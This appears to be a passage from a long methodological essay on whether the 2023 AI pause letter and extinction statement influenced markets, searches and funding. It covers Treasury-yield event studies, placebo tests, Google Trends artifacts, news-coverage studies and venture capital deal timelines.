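Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect of AI news on the yields of US Treasury bonds. A bond's *yield* is the annual return to a buyer who holds it until it matures, and it falls when the price rises. A Treasury bond pays the same whatever happens to AI companies, so its price shows how investors value future money without depending on their forecasts of those companies' profits.

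In the standard theory, both hope and fear about AI should raise yields. People who expect to be much richer in 2050 have less reason to save for it, and so do people who doubt they will be alive by then. A jump in yields after the pause letter would therefore not show whether investors had become enthusiastic or frightened, which is the point in dispute.

The version of the study from July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude share one date, 14 March 2023. Because 16 of the dates fall in 2025, many windows overlap, and simple averages would count some days several times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore fit a regression to the daily change in yield:

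```
Δy(t) = Σ(τ) Σ(j) α(j)·D(t, τ, j) + e(t)
```

D(t, τ, j) is 1 if day t is j trading days after release τ, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of j are days before the release, and in the main version j runs from −30 to 30. For example, Google released a model on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI released one on 31 January. The next trading day, 3 February, was two trading days after the first release and one after the second, so the regression fits that day's change with α(2) + α(1). Adding up the α's from the start of the window gives the typical cumulative change around a release.

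The regression assumes that every release has the same effect and that overlapping effects add up. With 30 unevenly spaced releases, it can estimate a separate α for each day of the window. It could not do this for GPT-4 and the letter if each had its own 31-day response, because it would have to estimate 62 unknowns from the 42 trading days that their windows cover together.

#### Measuring the role of chance

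Thirty events are too few for the usual statistical approximations, and many other things moved bond prices in those three years. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a permutation test, a time-shift test and a rank correlation test, all of which work with small samples.

The *permutation test* replaces the real release dates with *placebo dates*, which are dates without the event that researchers analyse in exactly the same way. The researchers drew 5,000 sets of 30 trading days at random, keeping the real number of releases in each year, and ran the regression on each set. The p-value comes from the share of these sets with a more extreme result than the real one:

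```
p = 2 · min[ (1 + number below)/5001, (1 + number above)/5001 ]
```

This is valid if release dates are as good as random within each year. It would fail if, for instance, one laboratory's release prompted others to hurry theirs.

The *time-shift test* avoids that assumption by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases have no effect, the real alignment should look like the shifted ones. The test allows releases to cluster, but assumes that daily changes in yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop releases after 7 July 2025.

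They found that yields fell around releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. The p-values below are corrected for the number of maturities tested, because testing many increases the chance that one will look significant by luck. The second and third rows divide the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events. "Faster" means that the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier in the 15 trading days on either side of the release.

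| Releases | Permutation, ±15 days | Permutation, ±30 days | Time shift, ±15 days | Time shift, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all releases together is moderate, with only one of the four p-values below 0.05. Doubling the smaller p-value from each test, as the paper advises for a single verdict on both windows, gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for time shifts. The evidence is stronger for the "faster" releases, at 0.014 and 0.06 respectively.

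The *rank correlation test* also uses the size of each change in the forecast. It ranks the 30 releases by how far yields moved and again by how far the Metaculus forecast moved, then checks whether the two rankings agree more closely than randomly shuffled ones. In the 15-day windows, the rankings agreed more closely than shuffled ones, with a corrected p-value of 0.003, and yields tended to fall most for releases where the forecast date moved closer. In the 30-day windows, the p-value was 0.441.

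Yields fell on good news about AI, although the theory predicts a rise. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations, including the possibility that AI gains go to wealthy people who save most of them, which increases demand for safe bonds. They also found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much differently around releases than around placebo dates, apart from short stretches early in the window. If 30 releases do not produce a clear pattern in Nvidia's shares over these windows, a single letter is unlikely to produce one.

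They compare the price of an ordinary Treasury bond with that of an inflation-protected one that matures on the same day, a method that could be useful for studying warnings. If investors see an extra 1% chance that money will stop mattering, whether through extinction or limitless abundance, both bonds lose 1% of their value and the ratio of their prices stays the same. Around AI releases the ratio rose for long maturities, so changing beliefs about such extremes cannot fully explain the price movements. After a warning, higher yields with a steady ratio would be consistent with investors taking extinction more seriously, but also with greater hopes of abundance.

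#### Open and closed models

Björkegren tested whether the result holds for other kinds of release. Andrews and Farboodi's main list consists of *closed* models, which customers can use only through the company's service. Björkegren added many *open-weight* models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify. His final list had 24 closed and 23 open releases.

Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds were 0.13–0.18 percentage points lower 15 days after a closed release and 0.11–0.15 points higher after an open one. When he pooled the two kinds, the effect was close to zero. There is stronger statistical evidence for the difference between them than for the rise after open releases, which in some of his tests is hard to tell from the general trend. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away, although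 this distinction matters a great deal in Andrews and Farboodi's results.

The two kinds of model use similar technology, so it is hard to explain both results as a response to AI progress in general. Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely or lead more companies to borrow and invest. The dates may also coincide with unrelated market movements, as Björkegren acknowledges.

Both studies examine releases, and neither tests the effect of a warning. The pause letter matters to them only because it fell in the window around GPT-4's release and could distort the result for that date. This hardly changes an average over 30 dates, and Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they left out any one date. The letter might have affected how they classified GPT-4, however, since a letter signed by famous AI researchers could itself have changed the forecasts on Metaculus. In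 a study of the letter, GPT-4's release could distort the result, and because there is only one letter, averaging can't reduce that distortion.

### Placebo dates for a warning

Placebo dates show how often a price movement as large as the one observed occurs without the event. If AI shares jumped 3% in a day every few weeks, a 3% jump on 29 March was not unusual. Even if the jump was unusual, placebo dates cannot show that the letter caused it, because other news that day could have had the same effect. Adding thousands of placebo dates does not solve this problem.

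The number of placebo dates also limits how small a p-value can be. If the real event has a more extreme result than all N placebo dates, the one-sided p-value is 1/(N + 1) and the two-sided one is 2/(N + 1).

| Placebo dates for a single event | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 29 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 39 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 249, every other trading day of 2023 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

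There are a huge number of ways to choose 30 days, so Andrews and Farboodi could draw 5,000 placebos, and their permutation test can give a p-value as low as 0.0004. Their time-shift test cannot give one below 0.01. A single warning has at most one placebo for each trading day, and windows of several days overlap, so even 249 placebos contain less information than 249 independent ones.

Using all other trading days as placebo dates would be a poor choice for the pause letter, because warnings do not fall on random days. The letter came out two weeks after GPT-4, when AI shares may have been unusually volatile. Suppose abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% on ordinary days and 3% in the weeks after a major release, and AI shares have an abnormal return of 4% on the day of the letter. If returns are normally distributed, a movement at least that large in either direction happens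 on fewer than one in a hundred ordinary days but on nearly one in five days in the weeks after a release. Comparing the letter with ordinary days would therefore make it look influential even if the volatility came from GPT-4.

A fairer set of placebos would be days that also came 11 trading days after a major release but had no warning. Björkegren used a similar idea to compare open and closed models. He drew his fake "open" and "closed" groups from the actual release dates, so every placebo day also had an AI release. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their test with placebo dates from other calendars, such as Federal Reserve meetings and big technology conferences, in case releases tended to coincide with those events. The fall in long-maturity yields around the "faster" releases remained significant.

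Matching, however, leaves few dates. Apart from 14 March, Andrews and Farboodi list 29 release dates, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.033. Only six of them fall between ChatGPT's launch and the end of 2023, when the market for AI shares most resembled that of March, and with six placebos no result can be significant at the 5% level. Some of the matched days also had major news of their own. For example, 20 November 2023, eleven trading days after xAI released its first Grok model on 3 November, was the first trading day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

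### Other news around the two warnings

There appears to be no published event study of the pause letter or the extinction statement, although an obscure working paper could exist. The studies of company valuation described in *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) deal with models like ChatGPT and generally find higher returns for companies more exposed to AI.

The closest study for warnings is Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and tested whether companies whose shares move with each type of news earn different returns. Only news in the misinformation category was reliably associated with a difference in returns, of about half a percent a month, and the peaks in that category mostly reflected coverage of AI policy. The category for failures of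 AI safety, where fears of losing control would mostly belong, did not produce a usable series. The study also measures the long-run reward for holding certain shares, not the response to any particular warning.

Someone who wanted to run the missing study would find the calendar crowded.

| Date in 2023 | Other news | Distance from the nearest AI event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Silicon Valley Bank fails | Two trading days before GPT-4 |
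| 31 March | Italy moves to block ChatGPT | Two trading days after the letter |
| 24 May | Nvidia publishes its sales forecast | Three trading days before the extinction statement |
| 30 May | Nvidia's value reaches about $1 trillion | Same day as the statement |

The bank's failure matters most for GPT-4, because frightened investors tend to buy government bonds, which lowers yields, and Andrews and Farboodi also report that yields fell around AI releases. They give the collapse as one reason for repeating their analysis with dates left out in turn. Their main finding holds when any one date is left out, but it is no longer significant without some combinations of two or three. For the letter, the collapse mainly makes it harder to define normal market behaviour, because there was a banking panic in the weeks just before it.

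Italy's ban limits how long the event window for the letter can be. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), an overview of the economics of generative AI, dates the ban to Friday 31 March, while *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) dates it to Saturday 1 April. To exclude the ban under either date, a study of the letter would have to end at the close of trading on Thursday 30 March, which leaves two days. With the standard deviation of 1.5% from the earlier example, the letter would have to move AI shares by about 4% over those two days for the result to be significant. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* came out on the first of them, so the estimate would combine the effects of both warnings.

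*Boardwalk Empire* reports that after Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian shares lost 1.3% over three days, 1.8% over five and 1.4% over seven, relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The letter was news in every European country but the ban applied only in Italy, so the comparison removes much of the letter's effect, along with GPT-4's. A loss of more than 1% across a whole stock market seems large for the blocking of one chatbot, and Italian shares may have fallen for other reasons that week. The pause letter's own effect can't be estimated with a similar comparison between countries, because it was news in all of them.

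Of the two warnings, the extinction statement came at the worse time for an event study. Fortune (2023) reported its publication on Tuesday 30 May, the first trading day after a long holiday weekend in the United States. Nvidia had forecast far higher sales the previous Wednesday evening, and its shares jumped the next day. *Boardwalk Empire* seems to merge that jump with a later milestone when it describes a record one-day gain of $200 billion that took the company to $1 trillion on 30 May. Investors were also following the fight over the US debt ceiling, which MacroBusiness' *Wall Street robots go long human extinction* (2023) mentioned alongside the statement. An abnormal return on AI shares that Tuesday would combine the effects of the statement, continued buying after Nvidia's forecast and three days of political news. Placebo dates could show only that the combined return was unusual.

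## Searches and news coverage

Search data can separate curiosity about GPT-4 from worry about the pause letter, because people type different words for each, whereas a share price combines everything investors have heard into one number. Searches also come from the general public, whose attention the warnings supposedly captured. The usual source is Google Trends, an index with several peculiarities that can make it rise or fall even when people's behaviour hasn't changed.

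### How Google builds the index

Google Trends is a free website that graphs the popularity of search terms since 2004. Google works from a sample, because the full set of searches would take too long to process. It divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest point on the graph is 100:

```
share(t) = searches for the term in period t / all searches in period t
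index(t) = 100 · share(t) / highest share in the download
```

The index therefore does not show how many people searched. If searches for AI rise by 10% in a week when all searches rise by 25%, the index falls by 12%.

The second line of the formula makes every value depend on the dates the analyst chooses. The shares in this example are invented:

| Week | Searches per million | Index, download ends in April | Index, download ends in December |
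|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release | 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Pause letter | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| A peak in the autumn | 1,000 | – | 100 |

Interest rises by 20 points between the two events in one download and by 10 in the other, but both are increases of 25%, so ratios are safer than points. Adding another term to the graph also changes the scale, as the Google News Initiative, Google's training programme for journalists, shows with the example of diets. If the analyst adds "ChatGPT" and it peaks at 10,000 searches per million, the values for AI shrink to 4 and 5. Google rounds to whole numbers, so at that scale a rise from 440 to 460 per million appears as an increase of 25%, while a rise from 400 to 440 does not appear at all.

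Joining two downloads can create a false change on the day under study. Suppose interest in AI is 300 searches per million on both 28 and 29 March. An analyst downloads one file ending on the 28th, with a peak of 400, and another starting on the 29th, with a peak of 600. The index is 75 (300/400) on the last day of the first file and 50 (300/600) on the first day of the second, so the letter appears to have cut interest by a third overnight.

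Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, recommend downloading overlapping periods and using the overlap to put them on one scale. This isn't necessary for the events of 2023, because Google Trends gives daily figures for periods of up to 270 days, and a single download from 1 November 2022 to 28 July 2023 covers ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both warnings. Days in a download of that length follow universal time, so searches made in California on the evening of 28 March count towards the 29th. Hourly figures are available only for the past week, so nobody can now retrieve them for March 2023.

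#### Samples, zeros and topics

Google draws a new sample each day, so the same request can return different numbers tomorrow. Requests repeated within 24 hours return stored results, as *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends* (2025) notes, so two identical downloads from the same afternoon are not evidence of reliability. Moon and Barlev repeated their requests on six days and measured the agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the downloads match perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.95 for series without zeros, 0.73 for series with up to 10% zeros, and 0.06 for series with more than half zeros.

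Google shows a zero when too few people searched for a term to pass an undisclosed privacy threshold, so zeros are missing data. A day with a zero in one download can have a high value in the next. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and this noise is most visible in rare searches. Hardly anyone had reason to search for "pause AI", the term most closely tied to the letter, before 28 March 2023, so its baseline may be mostly zeros and noise.

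An analyst can also request a *topic*, which groups searches that Google thinks are about the same thing, including synonyms, misspellings and other languages. This helps to separate Apple the company from apples, but Google does not publish which searches each topic includes. Some researchers think Google looks at which links people click after searching. If so, Google might have begun counting searches about chatbots under the topic "Artificial intelligence" during 2023, and that change would account for part of the topic's rise.

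In at least one documented case, a change Google made to its data produced a false rise. *Infodemiologists Beware* (2022) examined Google Health Trends, a restricted service for researchers that is separate from the public Google Trends website. In July 2022 Google changed how it sampled searches and applied the new method to all data from 1 January 2022. The paper compared weekly figures for 421 topics in 30 countries, downloaded a month before the change and again after it. For each year from 2019 to 2021, the old and new figures had a median correlation of about 0.96. For 2022 it was 0.26, and the new figures were generally higher. Someone who saw only the new data could have wrongly concluded that interest in hundreds of topics rose at the start of 2022.

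Analysts can also introduce errors by smoothing the data. A moving average reduces noise, but *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends* warns that it can delay peaks. If GPT-4 causes a spike of 60 points in week 11 and the analyst averages each week with the two before it, the spike becomes 20 points in each of weeks 11, 12 and 13. A third of GPT-4's effect then appears in the week of the letter.

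### An unexplained rise in 2025

On 5 June 2025, the Google Trends figures for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply. They stayed high until 1 August, then dropped back the next day to the slow upward trend of the previous months.

One proposed explanation was a consultation on high-risk AI systems that the European Commission's AI Office opened on 6 June. But it opened a day after searches rose and, at six weeks long, would have ended about two weeks before they fell. Another observer noticed in the summer that interest in AI risk had reached a record, and attributed about 70% of the peak to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler" in July. The incident may well have added to the peak, but searches had already been unusually high for a month.

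The shape of the rise makes me doubt that public interest explains most of it. News usually produces a jump followed by a gradual decline, but this rise started within a day, lasted eight weeks, and ended within a day. Automated searches could produce such a pattern. Google says on its help page that it removes most irregular activity but deliberately keeps some, because removing it would alert the people responsible. The page now describes this as very rare, which the older version did not. Google's own AI features also run searches in the background. Google says it filters these out. A fault in the filter might produce a similar pattern, but nobody seems to have evidence of one.

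One check would be to look at searches for "food safety" or "flood risk" over the same weeks. If these also rose on 5 June and fell on 2 August, the changes would almost certainly be an artifact of the data. If only the AI terms changed, the cause could still be automated searches for those terms, or something real that nobody has identified.

If an analyst ran a segmented regression with an event in the first week of June 2025, the estimated effect would be a large and lasting step, whether the event was a warning, a product or a speech. A fault in the 2023 data could cause the same error and would be harder to notice, because people expect interest in AI to rise.

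### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for each article. Because these are raw counts, they avoid most of the problems above. An article with 10,000 views on 28 March still has 10,000 when the analyst extends the period to December or adds another article for comparison. Subjects that few people look up have small counts instead of zeros that stand for missing data. The analyst can add up the counts for several articles, or divide by Wikipedia's total traffic if total readership is changing.

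Counts also make it easier to judge random variation. If an article averaged 10,000 readers a day and each decided independently to open it, the daily total would typically vary by about 100, or 1%. Real totals vary more because readers respond to the same news, but the calculation gives a lower limit, which can't be calculated for an index of unknown sample size.

Wikipedia page views have their own weaknesses. An article on the pause letter has no views from before the letter to compare with later ones, so older articles, such as those on artificial general intelligence or the Future of Life Institute, are more useful. Views can also rise because Wikipedia's front page links to an article or because Google ranks it higher. Automated programs add views too, although Wikipedia tries to count them separately. Page views don't show whether someone reading the GPT-4 article is a student, a worried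 parent or an investor.

If searches for "AGI" and views of the article on artificial general intelligence both jumped on 29 March, a fault in one company's data would be unlikely to explain both increases. That would still not show whether the letter or other news caused them, because users of the two sites follow the same news.

### Search data on extinction risk and current harms

An analysis from December 2023 used search data to test a different claim, made by many critics, that warnings of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. Its author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, complained that both sides asserted their answer without looking at evidence.

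Three pieces of evidence in the analysis count somewhat against the idea that warnings of extinction distracted people from AI's current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job displacement, even though extinction risk had become a prominent subject. Critics who focused on current harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, though grants can take months to arrange.

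For the statistical part, the author took Google search data from 1 January 2022 onwards and assumed that the causes ran like this:

```
general interest in AI ------> interest in extinction risk
          |                               |
          v                               v
     attention to current harms and their critics
```

Unobserved causes could also affect each of the three, as long as those causes were independent of one another. Under these assumptions, holding general interest in AI constant isolates the effect of interest in extinction risk on attention to current harms. The results are in *standard deviations*, the typical size of each series' fluctuations. An effect of −0.3 means that when interest in extinction risk is one standard deviation higher, the other series is 0.3 of its own standard deviations lower. That is a fairly weak effect, about the distance from the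 middle of a distribution to its 38th percentile.

| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Change in interest after the spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

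The analysis covered 14 topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, including algorithmic bias, the interval contained zero. Copyright showed the clearest negative effect, but the word covers far more than AI, and interest in it rose after the spring. As a check, the author applied the model to people known for their work on extinction risk, for whom one would expect positive effects. The estimates were positive for Stuart Russell (0.3), Max Tegmark (0.2), and Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom (0.1 each), but −0.1 for the researcher Paul Christiano.

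The author called this weak evidence because the model probably left out some confounders. It is still reasonable evidence against a large distraction effect. Interest in most current harms and their critics grew, which probably would not have happened if talk of extinction had drawn attention away from those harms.

#### Why this cannot show whether warnings promoted AI

The diagram has an arrow from general interest in AI to interest in extinction risk. If warnings advertise AI, people who hear about extinction risk become more interested in AI as a whole, so there must also be an arrow in the opposite direction. The model sets this effect to zero. This assumption was convenient for the author's question, but the dispute about the warnings is over whether it is true.

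The data could not have corrected the assumption. Suppose general interest in AI (G) and interest in extinction risk (R), both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.6. Either of these equations would fit:

```
R = 0.6·G + other causes of R      (interest in AI raises concern)
G = 0.6·R + other causes of G      (concern raises interest in AI)
```

Each equation explains 36% of the variation in its outcome. An analyst who believes that GPT-4 made people worry and one who believes that worry promoted AI will run different regressions, but both will find an effect of 0.6.

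If the missing arrow existed, holding general interest constant would also hide part of the warnings' effect. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in concern about extinction raises general interest by 0.5, and each unit of general interest raises searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.4. Concern would then raise those searches by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through general interest alone, but the model would estimate an effect of zero because it compares periods with the same level of general interest.

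To estimate effects in both directions, a researcher would need something that changed concern about extinction without affecting general interest in AI in any other way. The pause letter is unsuitable because the institute published it during the excitement over GPT-4.

### News coverage

Studies of the news consistently show that AI coverage increased enormously after ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 in the six months after, a 6.4-fold increase, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as tenfold.

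The researchers also found more alarm in the coverage after the launch. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, and the share of labels for warnings, mostly applied to forms of the word "warn", tripled. Two people read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase concerned specific abuses such as fraud. Vague or very broad threats from AI, which would include extinction, rose from 13–16% of the sentences to 28–30.5%.

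The study can't show that the pause letter contributed to this, and contains no such claim. The "after" period runs from 30 November 2022 to 31 May 2023. Of its 183 days, 104 come before GPT-4, 15 fall between GPT-4 and the letter's press coverage, and 64 come later, but the averages combine them all. The researchers have the publication date of every article, so someone could divide the same material by week and see whether the warnings began with ChatGPT or in late March.

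Counts of articles also depend on how researchers find them. Ryazanov and colleagues used Google searches, which may favour recent articles, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles in their sample came from before ChatGPT. They think these biases are too small to matter. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, identified 178,172 links to AI articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 but could retrieve only 31,252 (17.5%), because the others had disappeared or required payment or registration. If older articles are more likely to have disappeared, a count of the remaining ones will rise over time even if newspapers publish the same number every month.

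A single article may also both promote AI and warn about it. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, examined 55 articles from *The Economist* and Canada's *Globe and Mail* that mentioned both ChatGPT and education. The theme of overwhelming capabilities appeared in 27, fear and existential risk in 19, job losses in 18 and human-like descriptions of AI in 6. These counts total 70, so some articles must have contained more than one theme, and sorting such articles into "hype" or "warning" would be partly arbitrary.

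#### From newspapers to the public

The warnings could have attracted investment through the press only if readers responded to the coverage. The theory of *agenda-setting* holds that the news media have more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they think of them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites Swedish evidence for this from Shehata and Strömbäck (2013), who found that people came to regard an issue as more important when the traditional media covered it more. The finding concerns issues in general and was published a decade before the letter. It makes it plausible that coverage of the warnings drew attention to AI, but not necessarily that it increased investment.

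Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers, the latest from October 2023. Of these, 32 did not make risk a central argument, 31 concerned short-term risks and 11 long-term or existential ones. The number of pieces grew quickly from January 2023, before either warning, and most of the growth in pieces about risk came from those on short-term risks. The long-term pieces came mainly from academics, and the four by mathematicians all had the same author. The pause letter does not seem to have dominated the debate in Sweden, even though Tegmark, who initiated it, is Swedish and well known there. But 74 articles over many years are too few to detect a change within a particular month.

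### Search terms that could separate the events

A better test would use searches tied to each event and searches that suggest what people wanted to do next. Even well-chosen terms can have second meanings that complicate the results.

| Term | What a rise could mean | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "pause AI" | People have heard of the letter | Too few earlier searches; a campaign group called PauseAI began later that spring |
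| "GPT-4" | People are curious about the new model | The letter also names GPT-4 |
| "AGI" | People are interested in human-level AI | In the United States it also means adjusted gross income, and tax returns were due on 18 April |
| "AI jobs" | People fear losing their jobs, or want to work in AI | The words fit both |
| "invest in AI" | People are considering buying shares | Nvidia's results would raise it too |

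Searches for "AGI" meaning adjusted gross income make it hard to measure the pause letter's effect, since millions of Americans were completing their tax returns in the weeks after it. Google Trends lets users exclude words with a minus sign, so "AGI - tax" would remove some of these searches, but not those for "AGI" alone. A plus sign combines spellings, so "GPT4 + GPT 4" would include searches without the hyphen.

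A rise in attention to AI could reflect curiosity, concern, or an interest in building or investing, so each needs its own data series. Searches for "what is AI" mostly reflect curiosity, while "is AI dangerous" and "will AI take my job" are closer to concern. Searches for "OpenAI API", the service that programmers use to build products on OpenAI's models, suggest an intention to build, and searches for "AI stocks" suggest an intention to invest. The division isn't exact, because the same person may read about the dangers of AI and also buy shares in AI companies.

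Posts on Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on links, are a rough measure of interest among people who might build AI products. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports that 39 AI posts reached the site's top ten in the first quarter of 2019, and 337 did in about half of the third quarter of 2025. A large jump began in the last quarter of 2022, before both warnings. Quarterly figures can't show what the letter added, because GPT-4 came out in the same quarter. Daily counts from the same site could be more informative.

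#### Negative-control outcomes

A *negative-control outcome* is one that the event should not affect. If it changes anyway, something else must have caused the change. Searches for "recipe" would help detect faults in Google's data, since neither GPT-4 nor the pause letter should have affected them. They would not detect the influence of GPT-4, which is the greater concern.

To separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's, the control search has to respond to GPT-4 but not to the letter. One possible control is "ChatGPT essay", which students might type when they want help with homework. Suppose searches for "invest in AI" rise by 30% in the week after the letter and searches for "ChatGPT essay" rise by 20%. Dividing 1.30 by 1.20 leaves an increase of about 8% that the letter might explain. This calculation is correct only if the continued spread of GPT-4 raised both searches in the same proportion.

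That is a strong assumption, and students do not search evenly through the year. Easter fell on 9 April 2023, eleven days after the letter reached the press. If students searched less during the holiday, the control would fall and the letter would appear to have increased interest in investing. The control could also bias the result in the other direction. If frightening talk makes people try ChatGPT, as Merchant argued, the letter could also increase searches for "ChatGPT essay", and dividing by them would remove part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

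If searches for "ChatGPT plugins" were still rising at the end of March, that would show only that other AI news was still attracting people when the letter appeared. It is probably best to use several controls with different weaknesses and choose them before looking at the data.

#### Which patterns would favour each explanation

| Pattern in daily searches | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| "Invest in AI" climbs after 14 March and stays on the same course after 29 March | The release raised interest in investing and the letter added little |
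| "Invest in AI" jumps on 29 March, while the controls stay on course | The letter raised interest in investing, at least briefly |
| "Pause AI" and "is AI dangerous" jump, but "invest in AI" does not | The letter caused concern without attracting would-be investors |
| "Invest in AI" falls on 29 March, while the controls stay on course | The letter discouraged investors |
| "Recipe" jumps too | The data are faulty |

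A jump in searches for "pause AI" alone would not favour either side, since any letter that people heard about would produce one. It would show only when the news reached them. The important comparison is between searches about investing in or building AI and the controls, preferably within a few days of the letter.

Differences between places could strengthen the test. Moon and Barlev show that American searches about eye pain jumped in the week of the April 2024 solar eclipse and were most common where the eclipse was most visible. This geographical match makes another explanation unlikely. The pause letter had no path like the eclipse's, but newspapers in some countries and languages presumably covered it more than others. If searches for "invest in AI" rose most where searches for "pause AI" did, and interest in GPT-4 was similar everywhere, that would be fairly good evidence that the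 letter had an effect. The two searches might still come from different people in the same place. An experiment like those of the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi avoids this problem because the researchers decide who reads a warning.

The extinction statement would need its own set of search terms. Nvidia published its sales forecast six days earlier, so searches for "AI stocks" would probably have been high on 30 May even without the statement. Excluding searches that contain "Nvidia" would help, though people excited by Nvidia's results also look for other AI companies. Concern about AI is easier to study on that date, because a sales forecast gives few people a reason to ask whether AI could cause human extinction.

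Even a clear jump in searches for "invest in AI" would mostly reflect people thinking of buying shares. Startups' funding in 2023 came from a much smaller group of venture capitalists and large companies. They are too few to affect an index based on billions of Google searches a day, and they are unlikely to look for deals by searching for that phrase.

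## Funding rounds and venture capital totals

Venture capitalists are too few to show up in search data, but their investments can be tracked through *funding rounds*, in which startups sell new shares to investors. Startups usually announce these rounds, and firms such as Crunchbase and PitchBook record them in databases. Unlike share prices, these records show how much money AI companies received or were promised. Their main weakness is that they usually give the date of the announcement, and the investors may have decided months earlier.

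### From first meeting to database entry

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 investors at 681 venture capital firms for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019). For every deal it closes, the average firm considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of 28, discusses 10 among its partners, investigates about 5 in detail and makes 1.7 offers. The offer is a *term sheet*, a summary of the investor's conditions. If the startup accepts, lawyers draft the contracts and the deal closes. A deal takes 83 days on average, but this varies widely by type of firm.

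| Type of firm | Average days to close | Closing date if work began on 29 March | Closing date if work began on 30 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in information technology | 59 | 27 May | 28 July |
| Investors in young companies | 73 | 10 June | 11 August |
| All firms | 83 | 20 June | 21 August |
| Investors in mature companies | 106 | 13 July | 13 September |

A typical round announced in April or early May 2023 was therefore under way before the pause letter came out. The letter could not have prompted the first meeting, but it could still have influenced the round, for instance by leading an investor to raise or withdraw an offer. Some deals are much faster. Dowd (2023), in *It’s been a tough year to raise VC*, reports that the French startup Mistral AI raised more than $100 million in June, four weeks after its founding. Both the company and its round came after the letter, but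 also after GPT-4.

Small rounds can take much longer to reach the databases. Many young startups first raise money through contracts that leave the share price open until a later round. Hathaway (2019), in *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases*, explains that databases miss these investments until the company raises money at a fixed price and announces it. He compared successive editions of PitchBook's yearbook and found that the number of seed rounds (a startup's earliest) for a given year grew by 15–18% in the twelve months after PitchBook first published it, compared with 14% for early-stage rounds and 11% for later-stage rounds. If the letter led someone to back a two-person startup in April 2023, the investment might not have appeared in any database until 2024 or later.

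An early PitchBook total for 2023 left out the year's largest deal. On 9 March, Axios (2023) reported PitchBook's figure of $2.7 billion for all US AI companies since January. That cannot include the $10 billion that Microsoft was reported to be investing in OpenAI, although the two companies had announced their deal on 23 January. By 24 May, PitchBook's total was $12.9 billion and included the deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dominate generative AI funding* (2023). The two totals may not cover exactly the same companies. Subtracting the first from the second gives an apparent $10.2 billion of new investment between March and May, a period that includes the pause letter, but nearly all of it is the Microsoft deal announced in January.

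### When the large deals began

| Deal | First report of talks | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, about $10 billion | 20 October 2022 | 23 January 2023 |
| Anthropic, $450 million | 8 March 2023 | 23 May 2023 |
| Inflection AI, $1.3 billion | 3 March 2023 | 29 June 2023 |
| Amazon and Anthropic, up to $4 billion | – | September 2023 |

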